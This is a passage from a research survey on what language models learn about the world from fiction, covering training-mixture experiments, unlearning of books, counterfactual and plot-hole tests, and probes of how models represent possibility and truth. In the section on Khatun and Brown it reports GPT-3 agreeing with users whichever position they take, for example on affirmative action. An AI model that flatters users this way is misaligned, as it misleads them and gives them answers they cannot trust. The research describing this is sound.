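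Roland and So also had the models generate sentences by repeatedly hiding words and filling them in again. About half of the mixed model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions, though novels made up a quarter of its training text. The Wikipedia model produced sentences full of dates, places and institutions. One sentence dated elections to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, to 1902, about half a century before the first ones took place. The model had learned the style of an encyclopedia but got this date wrong, although it had trained only on text that people wrote to be true.

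Finally, Roland and So looked for the passages in unseen novels that training on fiction had made most predictable, taking one passage each from 50 authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point or another tense moment. In one, from Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love*, a man visits a woman in the hospital after a car accident. She tells him to go and get some rest. He clenches his jaw, which she takes as a sign that he wants to argue, but he agrees to leave and promises to come back with dinner.

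A model that fills in the words of this scene benefits from connecting a clenched jaw with an unspoken objection. But it could learn that connection from other romances, whether or not real men clench their jaws when they disagree. Popular novels also put two characters together on most pages, so a comparison with randomly chosen passages would strengthen the finding. The experiment shows a benefit from modeling characters as authors write them, but it can't show how closely those characters resemble real people.

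### Fiction compared with nonfiction

Adding novels to an encyclopedia doesn't show whether other books would have taught a model more, but a Norwegian project called Mímir compared fiction with nonfiction directly. Publishers had asked for payment if developers trained models on their books, and the government wanted evidence of what the books were worth. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40 billion words of text that excluded publishers' copyrighted books. They then continued training copies of it on different collections. One copy trained on about 117,000 works of fiction and another on about 360,000 nonfiction books.

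They tested the models on 28 tasks, which they grouped into nine skills. Fiction lowered the overall score by 1.40%, while nonfiction raised it by 3.22%. The separate scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, are more informative:

| Skill | Original model | After fiction | After nonfiction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judging whether a review is favorable | 69.54 | 74.16 | 76.30 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.51 | 47.99 | 56.51 |
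| Reading comprehension | 38.04 | 33.71 | 31.84 |
| World knowledge | 41.10 | 39.74 | 41.06 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.85 | 41.39 | 40.66 |
| Norwegian language | 38.28 | 41.18 | 52.48 |
| Summarization | 32.45 | 28.41 | 29.52 |
| Translation | 41.55 | 37.29 | 38.88 |
| Variety and readability | 59.66 | 64.33 | 60.14 |

Nonfiction's advantage comes mainly from the tests of Norwegian, which cover commas, grammatical errors and idioms. The score on those tests rose by 14.2 points, but the total for all nine skills rose by only 13.4, so the combined score for the other eight fell slightly. The overall averages therefore reflect how well the books teach careful written Norwegian more than how well they teach facts.

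The world knowledge tests include quiz and science questions. Training on fiction lowered the score on these tests by 1.36 points, but training on nonfiction didn't raise it either. The 360,000 nonfiction books very likely contained something new about the world, so the tests probably covered other things, or the model forgot some facts while it learned others. If these tests can't detect what a model learns about the world from nonfiction, they are unlikely to detect what it learns from fiction.

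Training on fiction raised the commonsense reasoning score by 1.54 points, compared with 0.81 for nonfiction. A collection of translated books that included both raised it by 3.48 points. Fiction's advantage over nonfiction roughly fits the argument about prediction, since stories depend much more on everyday knowledge than on quiz facts. But the difference is less than a point on a single test, which is too little to rely on.

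After training on fiction, the score for fairness and truthfulness fell the most. One test in this score uses questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. A model that had learned popular errors from novels, such as the idea that chloroform works in seconds, would presumably do worse on it. But the score also includes a test of social bias, so stereotypes in fiction could explain some or all of the drop.

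The experiment's design makes it hard to attribute these changes to fiction itself. The original model had already trained on out-of-copyright books, so there was no baseline without books. Both copies trained for the same number of steps, but the nonfiction collection had more than twice as many words, so the fiction model must have repeated its books more than twice as often and may have learned less per step. Both copies also got worse at reading comprehension, summarization and translation, perhaps because any long stretch of training on books alone makes a model forget other skills. Giving another copy the same amount of extra training on the original mixture would show how much of each change was due to the books.

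De la Rosa and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests may miss what models learn from fiction. They call for new tests of creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language, and for separate studies of genres such as fantasy and historical fiction. Fiction produced the highest score of any collection for variety and readability. The results are useful evidence about how more fiction affects a model's performance on existing tests. But they provide little evidence about whether the model used knowledge of the world to predict the novels, because the paper reports no losses on fiction.

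### Taking books out of a trained model

Training a large model from the beginning without books is expensive, so some researchers try to remove the books' influence afterwards. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. Their method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's internal numbers to make samples of the unwanted text less probable. It alternates this with ordinary training on other text to protect the model's other abilities, and stops when the model predicts the unwanted text as poorly as the original model predicted a scrambled version of it.

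Removing a subject from the training data can have fairly selective effects. When Zhao and colleagues removed Wikipedia's mathematics articles, the loss rose by about 2.3 bits per token on mathematics articles, by about 1 bit on physics articles, and by almost nothing on linguistics articles. This suggests that the model uses some of the same knowledge to predict mathematics and physics.

Unlearning could test the argument about prediction in the same way. If a model uses the same knowledge of everyday life to predict novels and to answer questions, damaging its ability to predict novels should also make its answers worse. When Zhao and colleagues removed books, the model's score fell from 78.18 to 73.01 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and from 48.46 to 43.30 on SIQA, which asks about social situations.

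These drops are weak support for the argument, because removing other text also lowered the scores. Removing papers on quantitative biology lowered the physical reasoning score even further, to 72.09. Removing computer code from GitHub lowered the social reasoning score to 39.76, though code is an implausible source of knowledge about social life. On ReCoRD, a reading test based on news articles, the score fell from 32.65 to 0.03 without books and to 0.76 without TeX, a language for typesetting documents. The procedure seems to have damaged the model's ability to do some tests at all, regardless of what it still knew.

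On CommonSenseQA, the English test that the Norwegian researchers adapted, the model scored 46.68 after books were removed from its training data and above 54 after nearly every other removal. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of passages from novels, removing books lowered the score from 73.30 to 63.21, the largest drop from any removal. The LAMBADA drop is expected, because a model trained without books should be worse at predicting book text. The CommonSenseQA drop is more interesting, because the test's short questions don't look like passages from a book. Together with the small gain in the Norwegian experiment, it is some evidence that predicting books and answering questions about everyday life use the same knowledge.

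But this evidence isn't specific to fiction, because Zhao and colleagues treated books as a single category, which they list among their study's limitations. Large book collections often contain more nonfiction than fiction. Roland and So cite an estimate that only about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train the first Llama were fiction. Repeating the experiment once without novels and once without nonfiction books would show which kind the commonsense score depends on.

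Zhao and colleagues also call books "high-impact" data, because removing them made 16 of the measured abilities decline by more than the average. Code for controlling a computer's operating system also qualified, with 14 such declines. A broad effect can mean that a kind of text teaches a model a lot about the world, or that removing the text damages the model in many unrelated ways.

### Changing the mixture of web text

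Developers more often train new models on different mixtures of text to see which mixture gives the best scores. This avoids the side effects of unlearning, because every model trains normally from the start. But most of these studies sort text by source or subject, and neither cleanly separates fiction from nonfiction.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Organize the Web* by sorting web pages by both topic and format. They trained hundreds of small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and which would do best on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. The predicted best mixture for MMLU had much more science and academic writing. The one for HellaSwag had more pages about homes, hobbies, fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials, a format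 that included recipes.

The HellaSwag result illustrates that fiction is only one source of everyday knowledge. A recipe describes what happens to butter in a hot pan more reliably than a novel does, because readers who follow the recipe will notice if it's wrong. But many HellaSwag questions come from how-to articles, so tutorials may help partly because they resemble the test. A test made from scenes in novels might have favored novels for the same reason.

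In *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) sorted training data by topic. They first trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on an ordinary mixture, then continued training with one topic making up 30% of the text. Science helped most, but text about relationships raised the average score by 0.88 points, slightly more than text about health did. This agrees with Roland and So's finding that what a model learns from novels is about people, although text about relationships can be nonfiction, such as advice columns, as well as fiction.

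The results for entertainment were less consistent. In continued training, more entertainment text helped about as much as more text on most other topics. But when Peng and colleagues trained models from scratch, using less of it raised the average by 1.09%. Entertainment includes celebrity news and film reviews as well as stories, so neither result isolates the effect of fiction. The reversal also shows how much the value of a kind of text can depend on what else the model has trained on.

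*Meta-rater* (2025) found that training models only on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, lowered scores on every type of task, most of all on commonsense reasoning. Sources outside the general web therefore seem to matter for everyday knowledge. But the experiment removed all of them at once, so it doesn't show whether removing books lowered the scores, let alone removing novels.

These studies can show which text is worth adding to training data to improve a model's scores on particular tests. Even if adding fiction helps little, knowledge of the world may still be useful for predicting stories, since the model may already have learned what fiction would teach it from recipes and news reports.

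### Why novels might be valuable

Developers have sought out books as training data. *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) describes documents from a lawsuit against Meta in which employees discussed the legal risk of training on pirated books and, in one exchange, called books "actually more important than web data". OpenAI gave each of two book collections 8% of GPT-3's training mixture, although they contained far less text than the web pages did. Elkins thinks the gains from books must have been large enough to justify the risk, but concedes that the public record doesn't show whether fiction produced them.

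Elkins offers several hypotheses about what novels might supply. A novel can follow a feeling to an action and then to its effect on other people, while much nonfiction reports only the outcome. Novels also show people changing their minds. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet misjudges Mr. Darcy and has to reinterpret what she already knew about him. A scientific report, by contrast, usually presents the conclusion its authors reached after correcting their mistakes. A novel can also follow many characters over hundreds of pages, each with only partial information about the others.

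If this is right, training on novels would reward a model for tracking who knows what and understanding how people respond when they learn that they were wrong. Roland and So's word lists suggest a similar knowledge of people. Elkins adds that fiction supplies worlds with consistent rules and meaningful exceptions, such as systems of magic, which could teach a model to apply an invented rule while assuming that everything else stays the same.

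Some of Elkins's other points count against treating novels as evidence about reality. Elkins argues that events in a novel should surprise readers when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards, and that a model of physical causes or history may not be enough to produce this effect. In a mystery, a casual dinner guest may turn out to be the murderer, so Chekhov's gun is a better guide to the plot than experience of real dinners.

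Elkins presents these ideas as hypotheses and acknowledges that other texts share some of these features. Diplomatic letters contain hidden meanings, and scientific papers document the correction of errors. An experimenter could test the proposal by replacing the novels in a training mixture with the same amount of biography. Biographies also describe feelings, actions and consequences, but they usually stay with one person's perspective. If novels teach a model more about partial knowledge, the model trained on them should better predict what characters will do when only some of them know a secret.

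### Why test scores are an indirect measure

Most of the scores above measure how well a model answers questions after training, whereas the argument about prediction concerns how much probability a model gives to the words of a story. A model could use knowledge of jealousy to predict thousands of sentences in novels without facing a test question about jealousy. It could also score higher on a test because fiction made it better at following long sentences. An average over many tests hides such differences, as the Norwegian scores for grammar and world knowledge show.

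Tests of common sense are also limited because the people who write the questions decide which answers are correct, so a high score shows agreement with what people ordinarily believe. A model of the writers' beliefs about the world would do at least as well on these tests as a model of the world itself, as it would in predicting novels.

A more direct experiment would keep the fiction the same and change the nonfiction. For example, researchers could train two models on the same stories, but give one model ordinary articles about how cold affects water and the other articles on an unrelated subject. They could then compare the models' losses on new stories in which someone leaves a bucket of water outside in the frost. If the model trained on the articles about cold did better only on the words that depend on freezing, knowledge from outside fiction would have helped it predict fiction.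 Moving the bucket beside a stove in half of the stories would test whether the model had learned more than which words go together.

Roland and So took a first step toward such an experiment when they measured the losses of their Wikipedia model, which had trained on no novels, on novels. To separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of how authors picture it, researchers would also need stories in which the two differ, such as thrillers that get the effects of chloroform wrong. Adding medical articles on the drug's real effects to the training data should then make those thrillers harder to predict, unless the model had also learned that thriller writers make this mistake.

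## How language models handle stories and hypotheticals

A language model might have a single representation of the real world and track how each story differs from it. If such a model reads that cats are vegetarians, it should change what cats eat, leave dogs and kitchens as they are, and infer what cat owners will buy. Researchers have looked for this behavior in trained models using single sentences, whole stories and measurements of the models' internal activity.

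### Vegetarian cats

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) compared the probabilities that five language models gave to two possible last words of a sentence. In one example, the models read "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and the two words were "fish" and "cabbages". Real cats eat fish, but cabbages fit the hypothetical. In another version, the first sentence began "Because cats are carnivores", which makes fish the right answer. The researchers generated more than 10,000 items like this from templates and also used 128 that psychologists had written for experiments on readers.

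A model could pass this test by learning only that "cabbages" tends to appear near "vegetarians". The researchers therefore added a version that kept the hypothetical but continued with "In reality, families feed cats with". The right answer is now "fish", even though "vegetarians" is still in the text. The table shows how often each model preferred the word that fits the hypothetical, such as "cabbages", on the template items.

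| Model | Hypothetical (higher is better) | Real facts (lower is better) | Hypothetical, then "In reality" (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 29.5% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 2.5% | 28.0% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 14.3% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 26.5% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 15.6% | 58.1% |

All five models shifted toward cabbages when the text said that cats were vegetarians. Only GPT-3 clearly returned to fish when the text included "In reality". The phrase made little difference to the other four, so most of their success seems to come from the word "vegetarians". But GPT-3 did much worse on the psychologists' items, where its preference for the hypothetical word fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

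Another variation shows how strongly single words affected GPT-3. The model read either "If the pet had loved vegetables" or "Because the pet loved vegetables", followed by a sentence about what people in fact feed the pet. The correct answer is fish in the "If" version, because the wording implies that the pet doesn't love vegetables, and cabbages in the "Because" version. GPT-3 preferred fish on 34.8% of the "If" items and 27.3% of the "Because" items. When the researchers added "rather than meat" after "vegetables", which doesn't change either answer, the figures rose to 48.5% and 47.0%, so the mention of meat made fish more likely whether or not it was correct.

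Li, Yu and Ettinger also report that models override a fact more easily when their knowledge of it is stronger. GPT-3 fits this pattern. Without a context sentence, it gave the unrealistic word the higher probability less often than any other model did, and it adapted best to the hypothetical. The evidence from individual items is harder to interpret. The correlations between a model's knowledge and its preference for the hypothetical answer are high (at least 0.61), but the paper describes both measures as the difference in log-probability between the same two words. If the subtraction ran in the same order both times, the correlation would mean only that a word that was likely without the hypothetical stayed likely with it.

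### The Eiffel Tower in Italy

These models are long obsolete, and newer work tests an extra step of reasoning. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. A model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris. Most people would answer "Italy", though one could object that in the nearest possible world where Paris is Italian, the city would never have held the French exhibition for which Eiffel's company built the tower.

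Researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing is right 50% of the time. When the premise repeated something true, such as that heavy rain causes flooding, the models were right at least 90% of the time. Other premises added something new. One said that heavy rain causes a boy called Timmy to eat vegetables, and the question was whether heavy rain improves his health. Accuracy on these questions was between 60% and 75%. When the premise contradicted what the models had learned in training, accuracy fell to about 50%.

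The last result may be due as much to the questions as to the models. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether excessive rain helps cacti grow. The expected answer is yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But a reader could reasonably still assume that too much water rots a cactus, which the premise doesn't deny. As with Twin Earth, the premise conflicts with something the reader would otherwise believe, and the question doesn't specify which to give up.

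Yamin and colleagues suspect that the errors come partly from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, which rewards agreement with known facts. If so, the errors don't show that predicting text failed to teach the skill. To exclude this influence, the researchers trained small networks from scratch on an invented language in which each thing and each relation is a single token. The networks learned a set of facts and how to combine two of them, much as someone who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France can work out that the tower is in France.

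Some networks were trained on hypotheticals only after they had learned the facts. They soon learned the shortcut of repeating whatever the premise mentioned. This gives the right answer when the question is where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy, but the wrong one when the premise is irrelevant, such as New York being in Canada. These networks never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises. Other networks were trained on a mix of facts and hypotheticals from the beginning, and their accuracy approached 100% even on the type of question that was hardest for them. They learned faster when a special token marked each hypothetical, as "suppose" and "once upon a time" do in ordinary text.

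This fairly directly supports the argument about prediction. The successful networks kept one set of facts, replaced a fact when a premise changed it, and still used the others. Ordinary training text also mixes facts with stories and hypotheticals from the start. But the invented language has no physics or people in it, and each premise changes only one link. Yamin and colleagues also warn that adding hypotheticals to training can harm a model's performance on factual tasks.

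### Finding plot holes

A story requires a model to keep many facts consistent for much longer than a one-line hypothetical does. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested this by asking models to find plot holes. Their definition starts from Lewis's work on truth in fiction. Let Φ be the set of statements that are true in a story, and let B be the beliefs that readers bring to it and that also hold in it. A statement φ in Φ is then a continuity error if

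(Φ without φ) + B ⇒ not φ

In other words, the rest of the story and the reader's background beliefs together imply that φ is false. Suppose a story opens with a sailor who has two wooden legs, and he later complains of cold toes. To notice the error, a reader has to know that a man with two wooden legs has no toes, because the story never states this. Since the definition uses readers' beliefs rather than facts, a plot hole can depend on a common mistaken belief.

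The researchers used language models to put errors into fairy tales, myths and other short stories. The models divided each story into three acts, picked a fact from the first act, and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each result. The test contained 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words. A harder version used 200 fairy tales averaging about 2,700 words.

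Models had to say whether a story contained an error. For a second score, they also had to find a sentence that caused the error and one it contradicted. Always answering "no error" earns about half marks on both scores, because about half the stories have none.

| | Short stories: error or not | Short stories: error located | Long stories: error or not | Long stories: error located |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
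| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| People | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |

On short stories, the best model matched nine undergraduates studying English. A simpler program that only compared pairs of sentences for contradictions scored 0.53 and almost never located the error, so the test requires some understanding of the whole story. On long stories, even the best models were only slightly better than always answering "no error". Allowing o1 and o3-mini to reason for longer mostly didn't help.

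The scores don't show how often a model needed an unstated fact, because the test doesn't separate errors like the sailor's toes from plain contradictions between two sentences. The mistakes are more informative. People mostly overlooked details. Models sometimes mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction, lost track of which characters were still alive, or reported magic in a fairy tale as an error. In the fairy tales, they were applying a fact about the real world that the genre had excluded.

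The opposite mistake appeared when Sclar and colleagues asked models to retell fairy tales in a modern setting. In some retellings, a horse still talked to its owner and nobody was surprised. Once the story moves to the present, horses should no longer talk, just as Hermione should no longer open doors with words once she moves to a coffee shop. The models changed the setting but didn't work out this consequence. A detector built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet found errors in 14% of the original tales and in between 27% and 53% of the retellings, depending on which model wrote them. The detector makes mistakes, so the increase is more reliable than the exact rates.

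All the models in the table are from 2024 or early 2025. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that newer models still make consistency errors when they write long stories, especially about established facts and the timing of events. It also counts deliberate contradictions, such as those that set up a surprise ending, as errors.

### Questions about events that never happened

If knowledge of the real world helps a model predict fiction, the model should have some idea of what happens in a story it has never read. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built *FictionalQA* to study how models memorize facts, but it may also test this. GPT-4o invented 100 realistic events and wrote 15 documents about each, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. It also wrote questions about them. The researchers kept 3,036 questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the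 documents, and turned each into a four-option multiple-choice question.

Before any training on the documents, Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, chose the right answer about 31% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and with so many questions the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The larger models tested also beat chance, while the weakest model scored close to 25%.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues think the likely explanation is that some wrong options were too easy to eliminate. One question asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon. The options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Only the last is a person's name, so it can be chosen without having read about the phenomenon.

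Eliminating the other options takes background knowledge, such as that a tie can't discover anything. But a model may need to know only that a question beginning with "who" needs a name, which is a fact about language. Llama-3.1-8B didn't apply even this rule reliably. Its first choice for the waterfall question was "tie", and it often ranked other obviously wrong options near the top. The result is weak evidence that the model used what it knew about the world. A better test would offer four people's names or four plausible causes, so that a model could beat chance only by knowing which kinds of people and causes suit the event.

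The researchers trained the model on documents covering two thirds of the events, mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary web text. Its accuracy on questions about those events rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. Its accuracy on questions about the remaining events, whose documents it had never seen, rose almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%. Training on web text alone produced no such improvement.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned general patterns in the documents rather than facts about particular invented events, though they couldn't identify which patterns. GPT-4o wrote about every event, so the model may have learned GPT-4o's habits, such as the names it gives to scientists and the phrases it uses for a moral. Such habits can help a model predict any invented text by a familiar author, but they contain no information about how waterfalls behave.

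### When reality leaks in

Some failures come from relying on reality too much. In 2022, GPT-3 continued a story that repeatedly described the narrator's friend Sally as a man, but it referred to Sally as "she". Most people called Sally are women, and the model relied on that instead of the story's description.

Another of GPT-3's mistakes from that year looks similar but has a different cause. The story said that Sally had no arms. The narrator then went for a run and passed John, Sarah and Billy, who each waved. When the narrator saw Sally, the model gave "waved" a probability of 35% and had her wave too. It was continuing a pattern in the passage, and the real-world knowledge that waving takes arms would have prevented the mistake. A contradiction in a model's story can therefore come from using too much knowledge of reality or too little.

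Stories can also include real things that don't contradict anything. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 out-of-copyright books. It outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in their evaluation of writing quality, but when asked for historical fiction, it sometimes included real historical figures who were of no use to the story.

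Napoleon exists in the background of a novel set in Paris in 1810, as most of Salomon and Rips's participants would probably agree. The model's mistake was to include a fact that holds in the story but wasn't worth mentioning. Zierstek and colleagues suspect that the model they started from had already been trained on examples of instructions and answers, which would make it more likely to display factual knowledge. As evidence, they note that after training on books it could still solve about half the problems in a test of school mathematics. The books may also have contributed to the problem, since many nineteenth-century historical novels include kings and generals. The researchers noticed the problem informally and didn't measure how often it occurred.

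Knowledge of the present can distort a model's stories about the past. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, describes earlier research in which researchers gave a modern model period prose and asked it to continue in the same style, but its output didn't fit the period. Further training on period texts produced passages that fooled simple automated judges but not human experts. The researchers tentatively concluded that a model may need to be trained on period texts from the start. As with the novels about the Titanic, a model that fills in the background with today's knowledge will mispredict what authors without that knowledge wrote.

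For *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024), Khatun and Brown had four models write 500-word stories in which a given statement was true, for example that unicorns exist. In every story based on a fictional statement, people start out believing, as they do in the real world, that the statement is false. They think unicorns don't exist until someone goes deep into the jungle and finds one. None of the stories took place in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals.

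Khatun and Brown see this as a sign that the models lack a stable picture of the world that they could alter for a story. But the wording of the request may partly explain the result. Saying that unicorns exist implies that this is news, so a story about discovering them is a natural response. Asking for a story about a farmer who breeds unicorns would test whether the models can treat them as normal.

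Khatun and Brown's main experiment used 885 statements, including facts, misconceptions, conspiracy theories and fictions. They asked nine models in four ways whether each statement was true, then claimed to believe it was false and asked whether they were right. Only two models, zephyr-7b-alpha and GPT-4 Turbo, gave reasonably stable answers. GPT-3 tended to agree with the user either way. For example, it described affirmative action as necessary to one user and unnecessary to another. This inconsistency may reflect a tendency to agree with users more than a lack of settled knowledge, and a model with that tendency could still predict novels well.

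### Telling the impossible from the unlikely

To write or predict fantasy, a model needs to distinguish events that are merely rare from events that need magic. The probability the model gives a sentence is a poor guide to this, because that probability also depends on how common the words are and how often people mention the events described. For example, people write about dragons more often than about the most ordinary events.

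Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, therefore looked inside the models. They used four categories of event, which they illustrate with ways to chill a drink. Chilling it with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences and recorded the model's internal activity at the final period. If r₁ is the activity for a sentence in one category and r₂ the activity for its partner in the other, then

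v = the average of (r₁ − r₂) over all the pairs

gives a direction that separates the two categories. To classify two new sentences, they checked which one's activity pointed further along v.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. They also worked on kinds of sentences the researchers hadn't used to find them. For example, a direction based on violations of physics also helped identify biological impossibilities. Smaller models did worse.

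The models' internal activity also predicted how people classify events. In one dataset, 5% of people said that someone could clean a cloud. A formula based on the activity of Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, predicted 9%, while one based on sentence probability predicted 57%. When asked whether someone could stay awake for five days, 53% of people said yes, and the activity-based formula predicted 67%. It was less accurate about staying awake for five years, predicting 25% when 5% of people said it was possible.

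The distinctions appeared in a consistent order as models grew larger and trained for longer. Models first separated nonsense from everything else, then the probable from the impossible, then the probable from the improbable, and last the improbable from the impossible. Young children also have trouble with that last distinction.

These models were trained on huge amounts of text about impossible things and still represented them differently from possible ones, as the argument about prediction would suggest. But Lepori and colleagues tested the models against expert labels and ordinary people's judgments, so the results can't show whether the models represent what is possible or what people think is possible. The sentences also appeared outside any story. A useful next step would be to put them after the opening of a fairy tale. If a model treats a story's magic as a local exception, it should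 stop representing a spell that chills a drink with fire as impossible, but still represent staying awake for five years as impossible unless a spell allows it.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did test whether the surrounding text changes what a model represents as true. They fitted a probe to the internal activity of Gemma 3, another model from Google, using yes-or-no questions about basic science and about the model itself. Let s(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, with higher scores meaning "more factual". The researchers then measured

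margin = Σ [s(q, true answer) − s(q, false answer)], summed over the questions

The margin is positive when the model's activity separates true answers from false ones in the right direction, and negative when the separation is reversed.

In one test, the model read a conversation in which a chatbot discusses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. On questions related to the conversation, the margin became negative, meaning the model represented false answers as factual. On unrelated questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, the margin stayed roughly the same. When the model read a science fiction story clearly presented as one, its representation of the facts changed much less.

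These results fit the idea that a model changes only what the text implies should change. The role-play changed how the model represented the topics of the role-play but not how it represented the physics of sound, and a story labeled as fiction hardly affected what the model represented as factual. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that playing Darwin barely changed a model's representation of truth, while playing a chatbot who claims to be a god changed it a lot. This may be because a model playing a chatbot has no clear boundary between the character and itself. Lampinen and colleagues also warn that what a probe measures may change over a conversation, from whether a statement is factual to something closer to whether this speaker should say it.

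### Where the knowledge came from

GPT-3 predicts that people would feed cats cabbages if cats were vegetarians, so it must have learned something about cats and vegetarians, or at least about the words for them. It could have learned this from nonfiction, because its training text included plenty of pet-care guides, which explain what cats eat, and recipe sites, which explain what vegetarians eat. The same is true of nearly every model in these experiments. To find out what fiction contributes, researchers have to vary the training text, as Roland and So did.

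The argument about prediction doesn't depend on models getting their knowledge of the world from fiction, however, as long as that knowledge helps them predict stories. The tests with vegetarian cats and plot holes show that models apply what they know to invented situations unevenly. These failures don't refute the argument, since models may not have learned everything that would lower their training loss.

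The small networks that Yamin and colleagues trained are an exception, because the researchers knew everything in the training data. The networks learned facts from plain statements, and learned from hypotheticals when to set those facts aside. Large models may similarly learn from recipes what heat does to butter, and from fantasy when to set that fact aside.

The same setup could test whether hypotheticals can also teach facts. The statement "If Paris were in Spain, people there would speak Spanish" implies that people in Spain speak Spanish, even though it describes an imaginary Paris. Researchers could remove some plain facts from the training text, leave in the hypotheticals that depend on them, and then ask the network about those facts directly. If it answered correctly, it would have learned them from the hypotheticals.
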